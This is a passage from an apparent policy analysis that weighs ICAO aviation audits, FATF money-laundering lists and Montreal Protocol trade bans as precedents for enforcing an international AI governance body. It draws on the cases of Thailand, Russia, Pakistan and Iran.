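A low audit score carries no penalty. ICAO has a separate procedure for urgent cases, called a "significant safety concern". ICAO defines this as a state allowing the holder of an approval, such as an airline with an operating licence, to keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, "resulting in an immediate safety risk to international civil aviation".

A committee of ICAO staff confirms the concern, and ICAO then notifies its member states. If the government hasn't resolved the problem within a set period (90 days in Russia's case), ICAO puts a red flag next to the country's name on its public website. Member governments don't vote on these steps, so an accused state can't use a veto or rely on allies to block them. This is probably the most useful feature of the system for anyone designing an AI body who is worried about a consensus rule.

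The flag concerns the regulator. It does not necessarily point to a fault in any particular airline or aircraft, according to a note on ICAO's *USOAP Results* page. ICAO gives the detailed findings to all its members, which can take whatever action they think necessary for safety.

### Who turns the planes away

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself, using ICAO's eight critical elements, under the programme described in its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. Like the IAIO, it judges countries rather than companies. Under FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country is in Category 1 if it oversees its airlines in line with ICAO's standards and in Category 2 if it does not.

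Category 2 is milder than a ban. After the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, the country's airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add any, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Airlines from Category 2 countries also can't sell seats under an American airline's flight number (code-sharing). When Bahrain got its first Category 1 rating in November 2024, its airlines gained the right to add flights and code-share "without limitation", according to FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024). A rating puts little pressure on a country with no flights to lose, and since 2013 the FAA has dropped countries from its list if their airlines have neither flown to the United States nor code-shared for four years and their regulators have had little contact with it.

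The European Union's Air Safety List, which dates from 2006, goes further. Airlines on the list cannot land in or fly over the EU, and the European Commission can list all the airlines of a country whose regulator it considers inadequate. Passport News' *Partially Closed Skies* (2026) counted 154 fully banned airlines after the update of 9 June 2026, down from 169 a year earlier. Of the 154, 126 came from 16 countries with failing regulators, according to The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026). These countries include Afghanistan, Angola, Armenia, Libya and Nepal. Some of the banned airlines have never flown to Europe, and the EU lists them to warn its citizens travelling elsewhere.

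The United States and the European Union impose flight bans voluntarily, despite losing some routes and drawing diplomatic complaints, because their own citizens fly on the planes and live under the flight paths. This gives each government a selfish reason to enforce the standard and largely removes the temptation to leave enforcement to others.

### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

Thailand shows the system working on a middle-sized country that depends partly on tourism. ICAO audited the country's aviation department in January 2015 and found that it had been licensing airlines without checking them properly. In March, before ICAO published a red flag, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding routes or charter flights, though existing scheduled services could continue. NokScoot, a new budget airline, had to postpone its planned flights to Tokyo. ICAO published the red flag on 18 June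 2015, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December.

The EU looked at the same evidence but did not add any Thai airline to its list of banned airlines when it revised the list that December. A Thai airline could therefore fly passengers from Bangkok to Paris while Japan barred it from opening new routes.

Thailand replaced its regulator on 1 October 2015, when a Civil Aviation Authority took over safety from the old department, which had also been running airports. The new authority hired advisers from the British regulator's consulting arm and made the country's international airlines apply for their licences again. Airlines that had not passed by 1 September 2017 had to stop flying abroad. ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October 2017. Japan and South Korea then lifted their restrictions, and NokScoot began flying to Tokyo in 2018.

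The FAA restored Category 1 only in April 2025, seven and a half years after ICAO was satisfied. The delay did limited harm because Thai Airways had closed its last American route shortly before the downgrade. For the same reason, the pressure to reform must have come mostly from Asia, where Thai airlines had substantial business to lose.

### Russia, 2022 to 2026

Russia's case began with its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, the EU and the United States closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and banned the supply of spare parts, and the EU told leasing companies to take back their planes, according to HotNews.ro's *Companii aeriene din Rusia readuc în flotele lor avioane*. This threatened most of the Russian fleet. About 850 of its 900 airliners were Boeings or Airbuses, and Russian airlines leased about 85 percent of those from foreign companies, according to Fakti.bg's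 *Wet lease! Russia asks Vietnam for planes due to fleet collapse*.

Many of the leased planes were registered in Bermuda, which the owners preferred because registration there protected the planes' resale value. Russia forbade the planes' return, and Bermuda suspended their airworthiness certificates. Russia then let its airlines register the planes in Russia as well, without the owners' consent, and issued its own certificates. Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one state.

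The sanctioning states acted before ICAO did. In April 2022 the EU added 20 Russian airlines to its safety list, which brought the total to 21, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News in Brief*. The FAA put Russia in Category 2 the same month. Neither step changed much, because Russian planes were already banned from European and American airspace.

ICAO notified its members of a significant safety concern on 15 June and gave Russia 90 days to resolve it. ICAO (2022) announced that its Council had called on Russia on 28 June to stop its "infractions" immediately. Russia did not, and the red flag appeared in September, when The Insider counted 560 aircraft on both registers. Russia also lost its seat on the ICAO Council that autumn. So a permanent member of the Security Council could not stop a UN agency from declaring it in breach.

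Russia has disputed the finding ever since. *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), a paper Russia submitted to ICAO's Assembly, calls the flag political. It points out that ICAO sent no auditors, that Russia scored 80.7 percent in its last full audit in 2014–2015, and that thousands of its aircraft had only ever been on one register. The complaint is partly fair, because the flag covers everything to do with the airworthiness of Russian aircraft, although the problem concerned a few hundred planes. But ICAO didn't need to send auditors to establish the breach, since both registers listed the same aircraft.

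Some states were still receptive to the charge of politics. In 2024, ministers from 18 states, including China, signed a declaration against "unilateral coercive measures" in aviation. When Russia tried to regain its seat on the ICAO Council in 2025, it got 87 votes, six short of the 93 it needed, according to AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*.

#### What it cost

In the summer of 2026, 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines were not flying, according to Kommersant figures in UNN's *Due to a shortage, Russia asked Vietnam to provide it with aircraft*. That is 19 percent, about twice the usual share. Airlines have taken some planes apart to keep others flying. HotNews.ro reported that Novaya Gazeta Europe counted more than 800 technical failures that cancelled or cut short a flight between January and November 2025, up from just over 200 in the same months of 2024.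 Russia's transport inspectorate temporarily grounded more than 480 aircraft, about half the national fleet, between 2023 and 2025, according to the Ukrainian outlet Ekonomichna Pravda.

Russia's paper to ICAO is more reassuring, reporting 1.6 accidents per million departures in 2020–2024 against an average of 2.0 for ICAO's members. Both accounts can be right, because most failures don't end in an accident and the Russian average includes two years before the sanctions.

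Hardly any of this damage comes from the safety ratings. Planes are standing idle because Boeing, Airbus and their suppliers may not sell parts to Russia. Ethiopia refused to lease aircraft to Russia in 2025, partly because it feared that the United States would sanction it too. But 61 airlines from 30 countries were still flying to Russia in November 2026, according to a statement by its transport minister, Dmitry Yadrov, reported by the Russian site AEX.RU (2026). In September, when Yadrov headed the country's aviation agency, journalists asked him whether ICAO could close Russian airspace, and he said it could only make recommendations, according to Vesti.az.

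#### Whether Russia complied

Russia has partly complied. Its airlines have been buying the planes, though it has not returned them as a group. In a typical settlement, an insurer pays the foreign owner an agreed sum, the owner drops its claims, and the plane can leave the Bermudian register and fly abroad legally. Russian airlines had taken at least 365 aircraft off foreign registers by the end of 2025, while 257 remained on Bermuda's, according to www1.ru's *Russian airlines removed 43 aircraft from the Bermuda registry in 2025* (2026). The red flag was still in place when Russia protested to the Assembly in September 2025.

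The airlines had a commercial reason to settle. A plane on two registers has no certificate that other states must accept, and its owner can ask a foreign court to seize it when it lands. Even China, which imposed no sanctions, reportedly refused entry to the re-registered Boeings and Airbuses in 2022. The convention did affect Russia's behaviour in this respect, but it made no difference to the war that prompted the sanctions.

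### Whether audits and bans make flying safer

Trager and colleagues point to a fall in accidents under ICAO, from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019. Airlines carried about nine million passengers in 1945 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, so on these figures the number of accidents per passenger fell roughly 900-fold. But aviation also gained jet engines, radar, flight simulators and instruments that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement ICAO caused. It is even weaker evidence about enforcement, because ICAO did not begin its audit programme until 1999, 55 years into the period.

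ICAO has tried to isolate the effect of the audits. It took the lowest annual rate of fatal accidents from 1975 to 1999, applied it to the growing traffic of later years, and found that the actual number of accidents was far lower than the result. However, this method assumes that without audits the rate would never have fallen below that earlier low, which is implausible because the industry kept buying better aircraft. ICAO itself credits technology and other safety measures as well as the audit programme.

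It also reports that countries tend to do better with every audit. Among 89 repeat audits in the past decade, 50 scores rose, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15.3, for an average net gain of 4.9 points. Since 44 percent of the repeat results got worse, the programme at best does little to help countries improve, although tougher questions may explain some of the falls.

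Comparing regions doesn't settle whether oversight prevents crashes either, because poor countries tend to have older planes, worse runways and weaker regulators all at once. Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, the highest rate of any region, according to figures from the airline association IATA in Business Day's *SA ranks eighth globally in world’s safest aviation systems* (2026). Sub-Saharan regulators also score lowest on resolving safety issues, which fits a link between oversight and safety, but 71 percent of the accidents involving African airlines happened to turboprops.

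A better test would follow countries that lost a rating alongside similar countries that kept theirs. Even then, there would be very few fatal accidents to compare. Of 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025, eight ended in a fatal accident, and two of those accounted for more than 77 percent of the deaths. A single crash can make a country's record look terrible for years, and a careless regulator can look good because no crash has happened. The Thai case better supports a narrower claim, that the threat of losing routes can make a government rebuild its regulator.

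### From aircraft to AI models

A country can enforce a flight ban because planes have to land there. Officials can refuse a plane a landing slot, and impound it if it comes anyway. An AI model can enter a country over the internet, so the IAIO's import ban would work mainly against companies that sell openly.

A country that keeps out an unsafe plane also protects itself. An import ban on AI would do this only partly. It would protect the country's own users from an unreliable product, but a model abroad could still help somebody make a weapon or attack a power grid. The self-interest that motivates the FAA would therefore be weaker for AI, which is an argument for the IAIO's strong version.

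The Russian breach was unusually easy to prove because aircraft have serial numbers and the registers are open to inspection. A prohibited training run leaves no such public record, so an AI certifier would depend more on what national regulators chose to tell it. ICAO's scores show that a regulator can do much better on paperwork than on inspections.

Aviation standards also rest on decades of crash investigations. When an auditor asks whether a country checks its pilots' training, nobody disputes that training matters or what an adequate check looks like. AI regulators have no comparable set of agreed tests. An early IAIO could check whether a country has a licensing office with staff and legal powers, but it would have much more trouble judging whether the models that office approves are safe. Countries can also dismiss a finding as political more easily when the standard behind it is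 disputed, and Russia did so even with a rule as plain as Article 18.

Sanctions on aviation have put more pressure on Russia over time, because planes need spare parts to keep flying and lose value when grounded. But about four fifths of the aircraft at its largest airlines were still in service after more than four years of sanctions. Sanctions would not wear down a trained AI model in this way, because it needs no spare parts.

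An AI version of this system would need to differ most in its pace. Thailand took more than two years to clear its red flag, and Costa Rica kept its good score for at least six years after its regulator stopped meriting it. ICAO gave Russia 90 days to respond before publishing its concern, which is long enough for a developer to start and finish a large training run.

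## Money laundering: the FATF grey and black lists

Dirty money usually crosses borders through banks, so banks have to do much of the work of stopping it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in Paris in 1989, writes the international rules against money laundering. Its 40 members are 38 governments, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine a government or freeze an account. It enforces its rules mainly by listing, which means publicly naming countries that don't adequately apply them so that others act on the information.

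### How a country gets onto a list

FATF's standard consists of 40 Recommendations for governments. Governments should, for example, criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and keep records of who really owns a company. More than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow the Recommendations, most through regional bodies without being members of FATF itself.

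FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluation, in which a team of officials from other countries reads a country's laws, visits for about two weeks and writes a report. The plenary, a meeting of all the members, then debates and adopts the report. The team gives one set of marks for technical compliance, which means having the right laws and institutions, and another for effectiveness. The effectiveness marks cover 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities convict money launderers and whether criminals can hide behind shell companies. A country that has an excellent law but no convictions should get good marks for technical compliance and bad marks for effectiveness.

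Bad marks send a country to FATF's International Co-operation Review Group. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, any one of these results was enough:

- failing marks (partially compliant or non-compliant) on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations
- failing marks on at least three of six core Recommendations
- the lowest effectiveness mark on at least six of the 11 outcomes
- one of the two lowest marks on at least nine outcomes, with the lowest on two or more.

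Members could also nominate a country over a specific threat. The country normally got a year to improve. If it didn't improve enough, it agreed an action plan with FATF, a senior politician committed the government to the plan, and FATF put the country on its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list.

Côte d'Ivoire joined the grey list on 25 October 2024, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Its reform plan included bank supervision, company ownership and prosecutions. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and agreed to send a team to check that the reforms were real. After a successful visit, FATF removed the country on 30 October, two years after listing it. Haiti, listed in June 2021, and Cameroon, listed in June 2023, are still on the list, and FATF (2026) noted in June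 that both had missed all their deadlines.

The black list, officially "High-Risk Jurisdictions Subject to a Call for Action", is for the worst cases. Under Recommendation 19, when FATF calls for enhanced due diligence on a country, governments must require their banks to ask more about who a customer is and where the money came from. Governments must also be able to impose countermeasures, such as forbidding the listed country's banks to open branches, limiting business with them, or ordering their own banks to close those banks' accounts. They should be able to do this even without a call from FATF.

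The lists after the October 2026 plenary were as follows.

| List | Countries | What FATF asks of other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Enhanced due diligence and countermeasures |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the listing into account when assessing risk |

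FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list and added no countries. It warned Myanmar that it would consider countermeasures if the country made no further progress by February 2027, and told Vietnam to improve by the same date or face unspecified "next steps", according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

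### Pressure from governments and from banks

A FATF listing has legal force only if a government gives it some. In the United States, the Treasury's financial crimes office tells banks about each change to the lists, and in October it told them to consider FATF's view when reviewing their obligations and policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Those obligations come from American law, according to National Law Review. The European Union is stricter. It keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which mostly follows FATF's, and European banks must apply enhanced due diligence to every country on it, including grey-listed countries, for which FATF doesn't ask for such checks. The list covers only countries outside the EU, so Bulgaria wasn't on it during its three years on FATF's grey list.

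Banks can also reduce their business with a country on their own. To send money abroad, a bank in a small country usually needs a correspondent account, which is an account with a large foreign bank. Suppose, with invented figures, that a New York bank earns $200,000 a year from such an account and spends $120,000 on checks. It also estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $500 million fine for missing dirty money, an expected cost of $50,000, which leaves a profit of $30,000. After the country is grey-listed, the checks cost $150,000 and the bank thinks the risk of a fine has doubled, which raises the expected cost of fines to $100,000. The bank now expects to lose $50,000 a year on the account, so it closes it.

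In this example the bank has obeyed every rule and nobody has ordered it to leave. It has no reason to count the losses of the exporter who can't get paid or the family waiting for a remittance. The fine is plausible, since US authorities penalized TD Bank about $3 billion in 2024 for weak controls on money laundering. FATF objects to such withdrawals, but its objection doesn't change the bank's financial incentive to leave. Its June notice states that its standards "do not envisage derisking, or cutting-off entire classes of customers".

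Private over-compliance of this kind is a great advantage for enforcement, because a government trying to avoid penalties can't lobby thousands of compliance departments the way it can lobby other governments. But over-compliance also makes the penalty hard to control. FATF cannot decide how much a grey-listing will hurt, and a bank that has closed an account may not reopen it when the country leaves the list. allAfrica notes that removal does not guarantee Côte d'Ivoire cheaper loans or more foreign capital.

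Cloud companies might respond in a similar way to a list of countries with inadequate AI rules, deciding that customers in a listed country aren't worth the trouble. But banks fear FATF's lists because their regulators can fine them heavily. An AI list would need comparable national penalties, and few governments have any.

### What listing does to laws and to capital

The political scientist Julia Morse tested whether listing changes national law in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She looked at how long governments took to criminalize terrorist financing as FATF requires. This is a useful test because the law has a clear date and many governments had shown little interest in passing one. Listed countries acted sooner than comparable unlisted ones. She argues that this is because banks and investors treat the list as information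 about risk, so governments that need foreign capital hurry to get off it.

FATF doesn't list countries at random, so the effect of listing is hard to isolate. A listed government also gets an action plan, advisers and a deadline, which might have produced some of the laws even without market pressure. A criminal statute is also about the easiest reform for a government to deliver, since it needs only a single majority vote in parliament.

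*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, gives the best-known estimate of the economic damage. It covers 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and uses machine learning to select the most important economic indicators to control for. When a country was on the grey list, its capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, which would be $7.6 billion for a $100 billion economy. Foreign direct investment alone fell by 3.0 percent of GDP. These are large effects, given that the FATF formally asks only for attention to grey-listed countries.

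That figure may be too high, because countries are often added to the list during a political crisis or banking scandal that would scare off investors anyway. The method can only control for measured factors.

Payments data suggest a milder effect. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. It found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. Robert Kudrle's *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009) examined banking flows after the blacklists of the early 2000s and found no substantial, consistent harm. Tax havens may be a special case, because the secrecy that gets them blacklisted also attracts some of their customers.

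The results may differ because the studies cover different countries and periods, and because investment could fall sharply while ordinary trade payments continue. Together, the studies support the view that listing often hurts open, middle-income economies, though no one has established by how much.

### Better laws and uncertain results

Governments have passed the laws, but many don't enforce them well. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that satisfactory compliance with the Recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. The same FATF review found that about half of the countries assessed had adequate laws for finding out who controls a company, but only 9 percent were doing it effectively. ICAO's audits also show a gap between laws and enforcement, though a smaller one.

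The gap is widest in poor countries. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 percent of the outcomes assessed in least developed countries received the lowest mark, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

After more than three decades, FATF still can't show that any of this has reduced money laundering, because nobody can measure money laundering well. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that the authorities seized perhaps 0.2 percent of criminal proceeds moving through the financial system. Such estimates are too rough to show a trend. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) argues that the whole system has almost no impact on criminal finances, but it counts only seized money and so ignores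 any crime that stricter banks have deterred.

An AI body's results might be easier to measure, at least for the largest training runs, because there are far fewer of them than suspicious payments.

### Pakistan and the search for three friends

FATF decides by consensus in closed meetings and does not publish who said what. Pakistan's case gave outsiders an unusual view of the process.

In February 2018 the United States, with support from Britain, France and Germany, proposed grey-listing Pakistan for failing to stop the financing of armed groups such as Lashkar-e-Taiba, which carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Pakistan was not a member of FATF, but China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia objected on its behalf. Pakistan's foreign minister announced on Twitter that the country had won a three-month reprieve. The Americans reopened the question within days. Saudi Arabia and China dropped their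 objections, leaving Turkey as the only objector, and the listing took effect in June.

Press reports at the time said that at least three members had to hold out to stop a listing, so FATF's consensus rule is a little weaker than a true veto. But those members can protect a country without leaving a public record, while a permanent member of the Security Council has to cast its veto openly.

Pakistan then did much of what FATF wanted. It accepted a 27-point plan, and FATF added seven points in 2021. Parliament rewrote the country's financial crime laws. In 2020 a court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing offences, after Pakistani authorities had repeatedly detained and released him for years. FATF removed Pakistan from the grey list in October 2022. India doubts that the change will last, and it pressed FATF to relist Pakistan after gunmen killed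 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025. FATF condemned the attack but did not relist Pakistan.

### Russia, listed in 2000 but not in 2024

FATF put Russia and 14 other jurisdictions on its first blacklist in June 2000, and Russia's permanent seat on the Security Council did not prevent this. Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001 and created an agency to track suspicious payments. FATF took it off the list in October 2002 and admitted it as a member in 2003.

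At that time Russia wanted access to Western finance, and the United States and its allies dominated FATF. China joined later, in 2007, followed by India in 2010 and Saudi Arabia in 2019. Each new member made FATF's standards more widely accepted, but also gave Russia another member that might take its side.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FATF first restricted Russia's role and then, on 24 February 2023, suspended its membership. FATF had never suspended a member, according to Orrick's *FATF suspends Russia’s task force membership* (2023). Russia must still apply the standards. Suspension keeps Russian officials out of the meetings, but unlike a listing, it gives foreign banks no reason to look harder at Russian payments. Ukraine has therefore repeatedly asked FATF to put Russia on a list.

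Russia took that threat seriously enough to lobby other governments before the June 2023 plenary, according to documents obtained by Bloomberg (Nardelli, 2023, *Russia Lobbies Mexico, MidEast to Stave Off New FATF Restrictions*). It told Turkey and the United Arab Emirates that listing Russia would cost each of them almost 1 percent of GDP in trade and investment. It warned Saudi Arabia of risks to a planned nuclear power plant, and Mexico of risks to projects involving the oil company Lukoil. It told India that the projects at risk included arms exports and the Kudankulam nuclear plant (The Wire, 2023). Russia also complained to these governments that nobody had spoken up against its suspension.

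That complaint may explain how FATF could agree by consensus to suspend Russia. Members that would have opposed a listing apparently did not object to a suspension, which cost their own banks nothing.

FATF did not list Russia in June 2023. In a statement carried by Ukrinform, Ukraine's finance ministry acknowledged how hard it was to reach consensus across such a broad membership. Ukraine tried again in October 2024 with a dossier on Russia's dealings with Iran and North Korea. RBC-Ukraine's *FATF doesn't add Russia to blacklist, as several countries oppose* reports, citing Reuters sources, that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa opposed a listing, which gave Russia more than the three supporters it needed. Brazil was reportedly opposed too. Tom Keatinge, of the London research group RUSI, described FATF as "fractured" on geopolitics in the Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering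 watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* (2024).

The objectors were protecting their interests, but they also had an argument. FATF's lists are supposed to reflect how well a country controls illicit finance, and Russia's last full evaluation, in 2019, had found far too few failings to trigger a review. Ukraine's case rested largely on deliberate acts by the Russian state, such as buying weapons from blacklisted countries. FATF's evaluators look for weak regulators and are less well equipped to deal with a competent government that breaks the rules as a matter of policy. A great power that authorized a prohibited AI training run would be that kind of offender.

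FATF did give its members some justification for acting alone. In February 2024 it noted Russia's growing financial ties with countries under countermeasures and observed that many members were already taking steps to protect themselves (FATF 2024). On 3 December 2025 the European Commission added Russia to the EU's own high-risk list. OSW's *Russia added to the EU’s ‘blacklist’ of money-laundering jurisdictions* (2025) reports that the Commission found Russia fell short of FATF's standards in several key areas, though FATF had not listed it. The listing requires European banks to apply enhanced due diligence to clients with Russian connections.

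The EU's decision avoided the consensus rule but had a much smaller reach than a FATF listing. European banks had already cut most of their Russian business because of sanctions. A FATF listing would have mattered more in Turkey, India and the Gulf, where banks have no duty to follow the EU's list.

FATF's interest in the question seems to have faded. It issued separate statements on Russia from 2022 to 2024 but not in June 2026, according to OBOZ.UA's *Почему Россия выпала из поля зрения FATF* (2026). The Ukrainian article blames Kyiv's financial monitoring agency for the lack of one. In October FATF continued Russia's suspension and left it off both lists.

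### Iran and North Korea after years on the black list

FATF first called for countermeasures against Iran in 2009 and against North Korea in 2011. It suspended the call against Iran in 2016, when Iran agreed to an action plan, and restored it in full in 2020 because Iran had not completed the plan. FATF has never come close to lifting the call against North Korea.

Iran's politicians have argued for a decade about whether to comply with FATF. Supporters point out that even banks in friendly countries cite the listing when they refuse Iranian payments. Opponents fear that financial transparency would expose the channels Iran uses to get around American sanctions and to fund allied armed groups. In 2025 Iran approved the UN convention against terrorist financing with conditions, and FATF kept Iran on the list. In October 2026 FATF was still asking Iran to make terrorist financing a crime in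 line with its standards, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

Listing gives a government in this position little extra reason to change. If Iran satisfied FATF, most large banks would still refuse its money because of other sanctions. The United States threatens to cut off foreign companies and banks that do business with Iran, and it widened those threats in August 2026 in a campaign called Operation Economic Outcast, according to Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026). The Security Council has also imposed sanctions on Iran.

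Iran's isolation is also incomplete. The US Treasury identified about $14.7 billion in transactions between January 2025 and August 2026 that were "potentially linked" to Iranian shadow banking, meaning exchange houses and front companies that move money outside normal channels. This is an estimate, and nobody has proved the money was Iran's, according to Gulf News' *Nearly $15 billion in possible Iranian 'shadow banking' flagged by US Treasury* (2026). The Treasury also proposed to cut Banque Misr UAE off from American banks over billions in suspected Iranian funds, according to U.S. Treasury's *Iran’s Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast*. FATF had taken the Emirates off its grey list in February 2024.

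North Korea has even less to lose when banks refuse its business. It has turned to theft, and the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Both countries also trade with Russia, which has its own reasons to build payment channels outside the Western system. States shut out of the main market can trade with one another, and the same could happen with AI chips if enough capable countries were left uncertified.

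### Who writes the rules

None of the 18 governments on the grey list is itself a member of FATF, though Kuwait belongs to the Gulf Cooperation Council, which is. The members write the Recommendations and decide who has broken them, and the penalties fall mostly on non-members. Critics add that large sums of dirty money pass through London and New York, yet FATF has never listed Britain or the United States. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest mark on company ownership, but the country's other marks were too high for it to be referred for possible listing. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and will publish it in December.

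Poor countries also complain that a government with few trained investigators and company records kept on paper will get low ratings however honest it is, and that when banks leave as a result, the country loses the remittances and aid payments they handled.

FATF's first answer is that it lists members too. It grey-listed Iceland, Turkey and South Africa while they were members. That is a fair point, although non-members such as Haiti lack a member's chance to defend itself in the meetings where FATF decides on listings.

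FATF has also changed its criteria. Since October 2024 its review group has given priority to FATF members, high-income countries and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion in assets, twice the old threshold. The group reviews a least developed country only if members agree that it poses a significant risk, and gives it two years instead of one to improve before listing. FATF expected the change to halve the number of least developed countries under review in the next round. None of the four countries it added in 2026 (Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Iraq) is on the UN's list of least developed countries, but four cases are too few to show a trend.

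Other changes deal with side effects. In June 2026 FATF amended Recommendation 6, on terrorist sanctions, so that asset freezes don't block humanitarian aid, according to the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Підсумки Пленарного засідання FATF, 17-19 червня 2026 року* (2026). In October it agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little administrative capacity. Barbados, Namibia and Thailand attended that meeting as guests in their own right but did not become members, and the same 40 members will write the next version of the rules.

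An AI certifier could copy the size threshold, since a country with no large data centres has little to license. But it would have to count chips instead of bank assets, and update the count regularly. A money laundering centre takes years to build up $10 billion in bank assets, while a foreign developer could fill a new data centre in a very poor country within months.

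## Import bans under the ozone treaty and in the shrimp dispute

FATF relies on banks to act on its lists. The IAIO would rely more on customs offices and market regulators, which would have to keep out goods and services that depend on AI from uncertified countries. Governments have tried similar bans before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, members stopped buying certain chemicals from non-members. The United States barred shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, and four Asian governments challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

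### Three bans in the ozone treaty

The treaty mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used as coolants, in spray cans and to clean electronics. Article 4 provided for three bans on imports from countries outside the treaty, each harder to enforce than the one before.

The first ban, from 1990, covered the chemicals themselves. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), the treaty's consolidated text, excludes chemicals inside manufactured products from its definition of controlled substances, so the ban applied to a drum of coolant but not to a fridge. To close that gap with a second ban, members drew up a list of products containing CFCs, such as fridges, car air conditioners and aerosols, and stopped importing them from non-members in 1993. Inspectors could check a fridge by reading its label or testing what was in its pipes.

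The third ban would have covered products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards washed in a CFC that then evaporated. In 1992 the members asked their technical panel to study whether the ban could work. A year later, in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they concluded that it was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to keep reviewing the question. They never introduced the ban. The decision gives no reasons, but a clean circuit board looks the same whichever solvent washed it. Most large exporters of electronics had also joined the treaty by then, so the ban would have affected few products.

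Article 4 of the ozone treaty applied to non-members, and membership was public. The IAIO's ban would instead depend on a judgement about how well a country regulates AI, and the country could dispute that judgement. The ozone treaty requires a similar judgement only when a non-member asks for an exemption, which members can grant if they find it in full compliance.

### Why countries joined

Twenty-four countries signed the treaty in September 1987, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. The trade bans were probably part of the reason. South Korea had been planning to expand its CFC production, but it also exported fridges, cars and electronics to members of the treaty. It joined in 1992, and Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) cites it as a country that the trade measures persuaded to join.

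China and India wanted money, and in 1990 the ozone treaty's members set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs. It had $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if those two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A ban on selling CFCs to countries outside the treaty was due in January 1993. Both governments therefore faced the threat and the offer of aid at about the same time, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more.

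Giving up CFCs also turned out to be cheap. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and substitutes for most uses followed within a few years. American officials estimated at the time that cutting CFCs would pay for itself, mainly through fewer skin cancers, even if the United States acted alone. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* notes that some scholars attribute the European Community's quick compliance to ozone being a "benign" problem, meaning that its members wanted much the same thing. Limits on AI would be much harder to accept, because a government that restrains its developers gives up something that its rivals want and that no other technology would replace.

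The treaty has dealt with a breach by one permanent member of the Security Council. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports over its objection, but they also arranged aid. Russia closed its last plants in 2000, with foreign governments paying part of the cost. The members achieved this without a Council decision, though the case mostly shows that they could pay Russia to close a few ageing factories it had little reason to keep.

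Trager and colleagues also cite broader evidence that trade penalties work, but they misread their source. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, pooled the results of earlier studies of treaties. Trager and colleagues cite the paper for two claims, that agreements with a trade component do better and that agreements do best when their enforcement provisions are linked to trade and finance laws. But Hoffman and colleagues sorted treaties by subject, and the ones that worked were *about* trade and finance, such as the agreement that lowered tariffs. An AI safety agreement with an import ban attached would not belong to that group.

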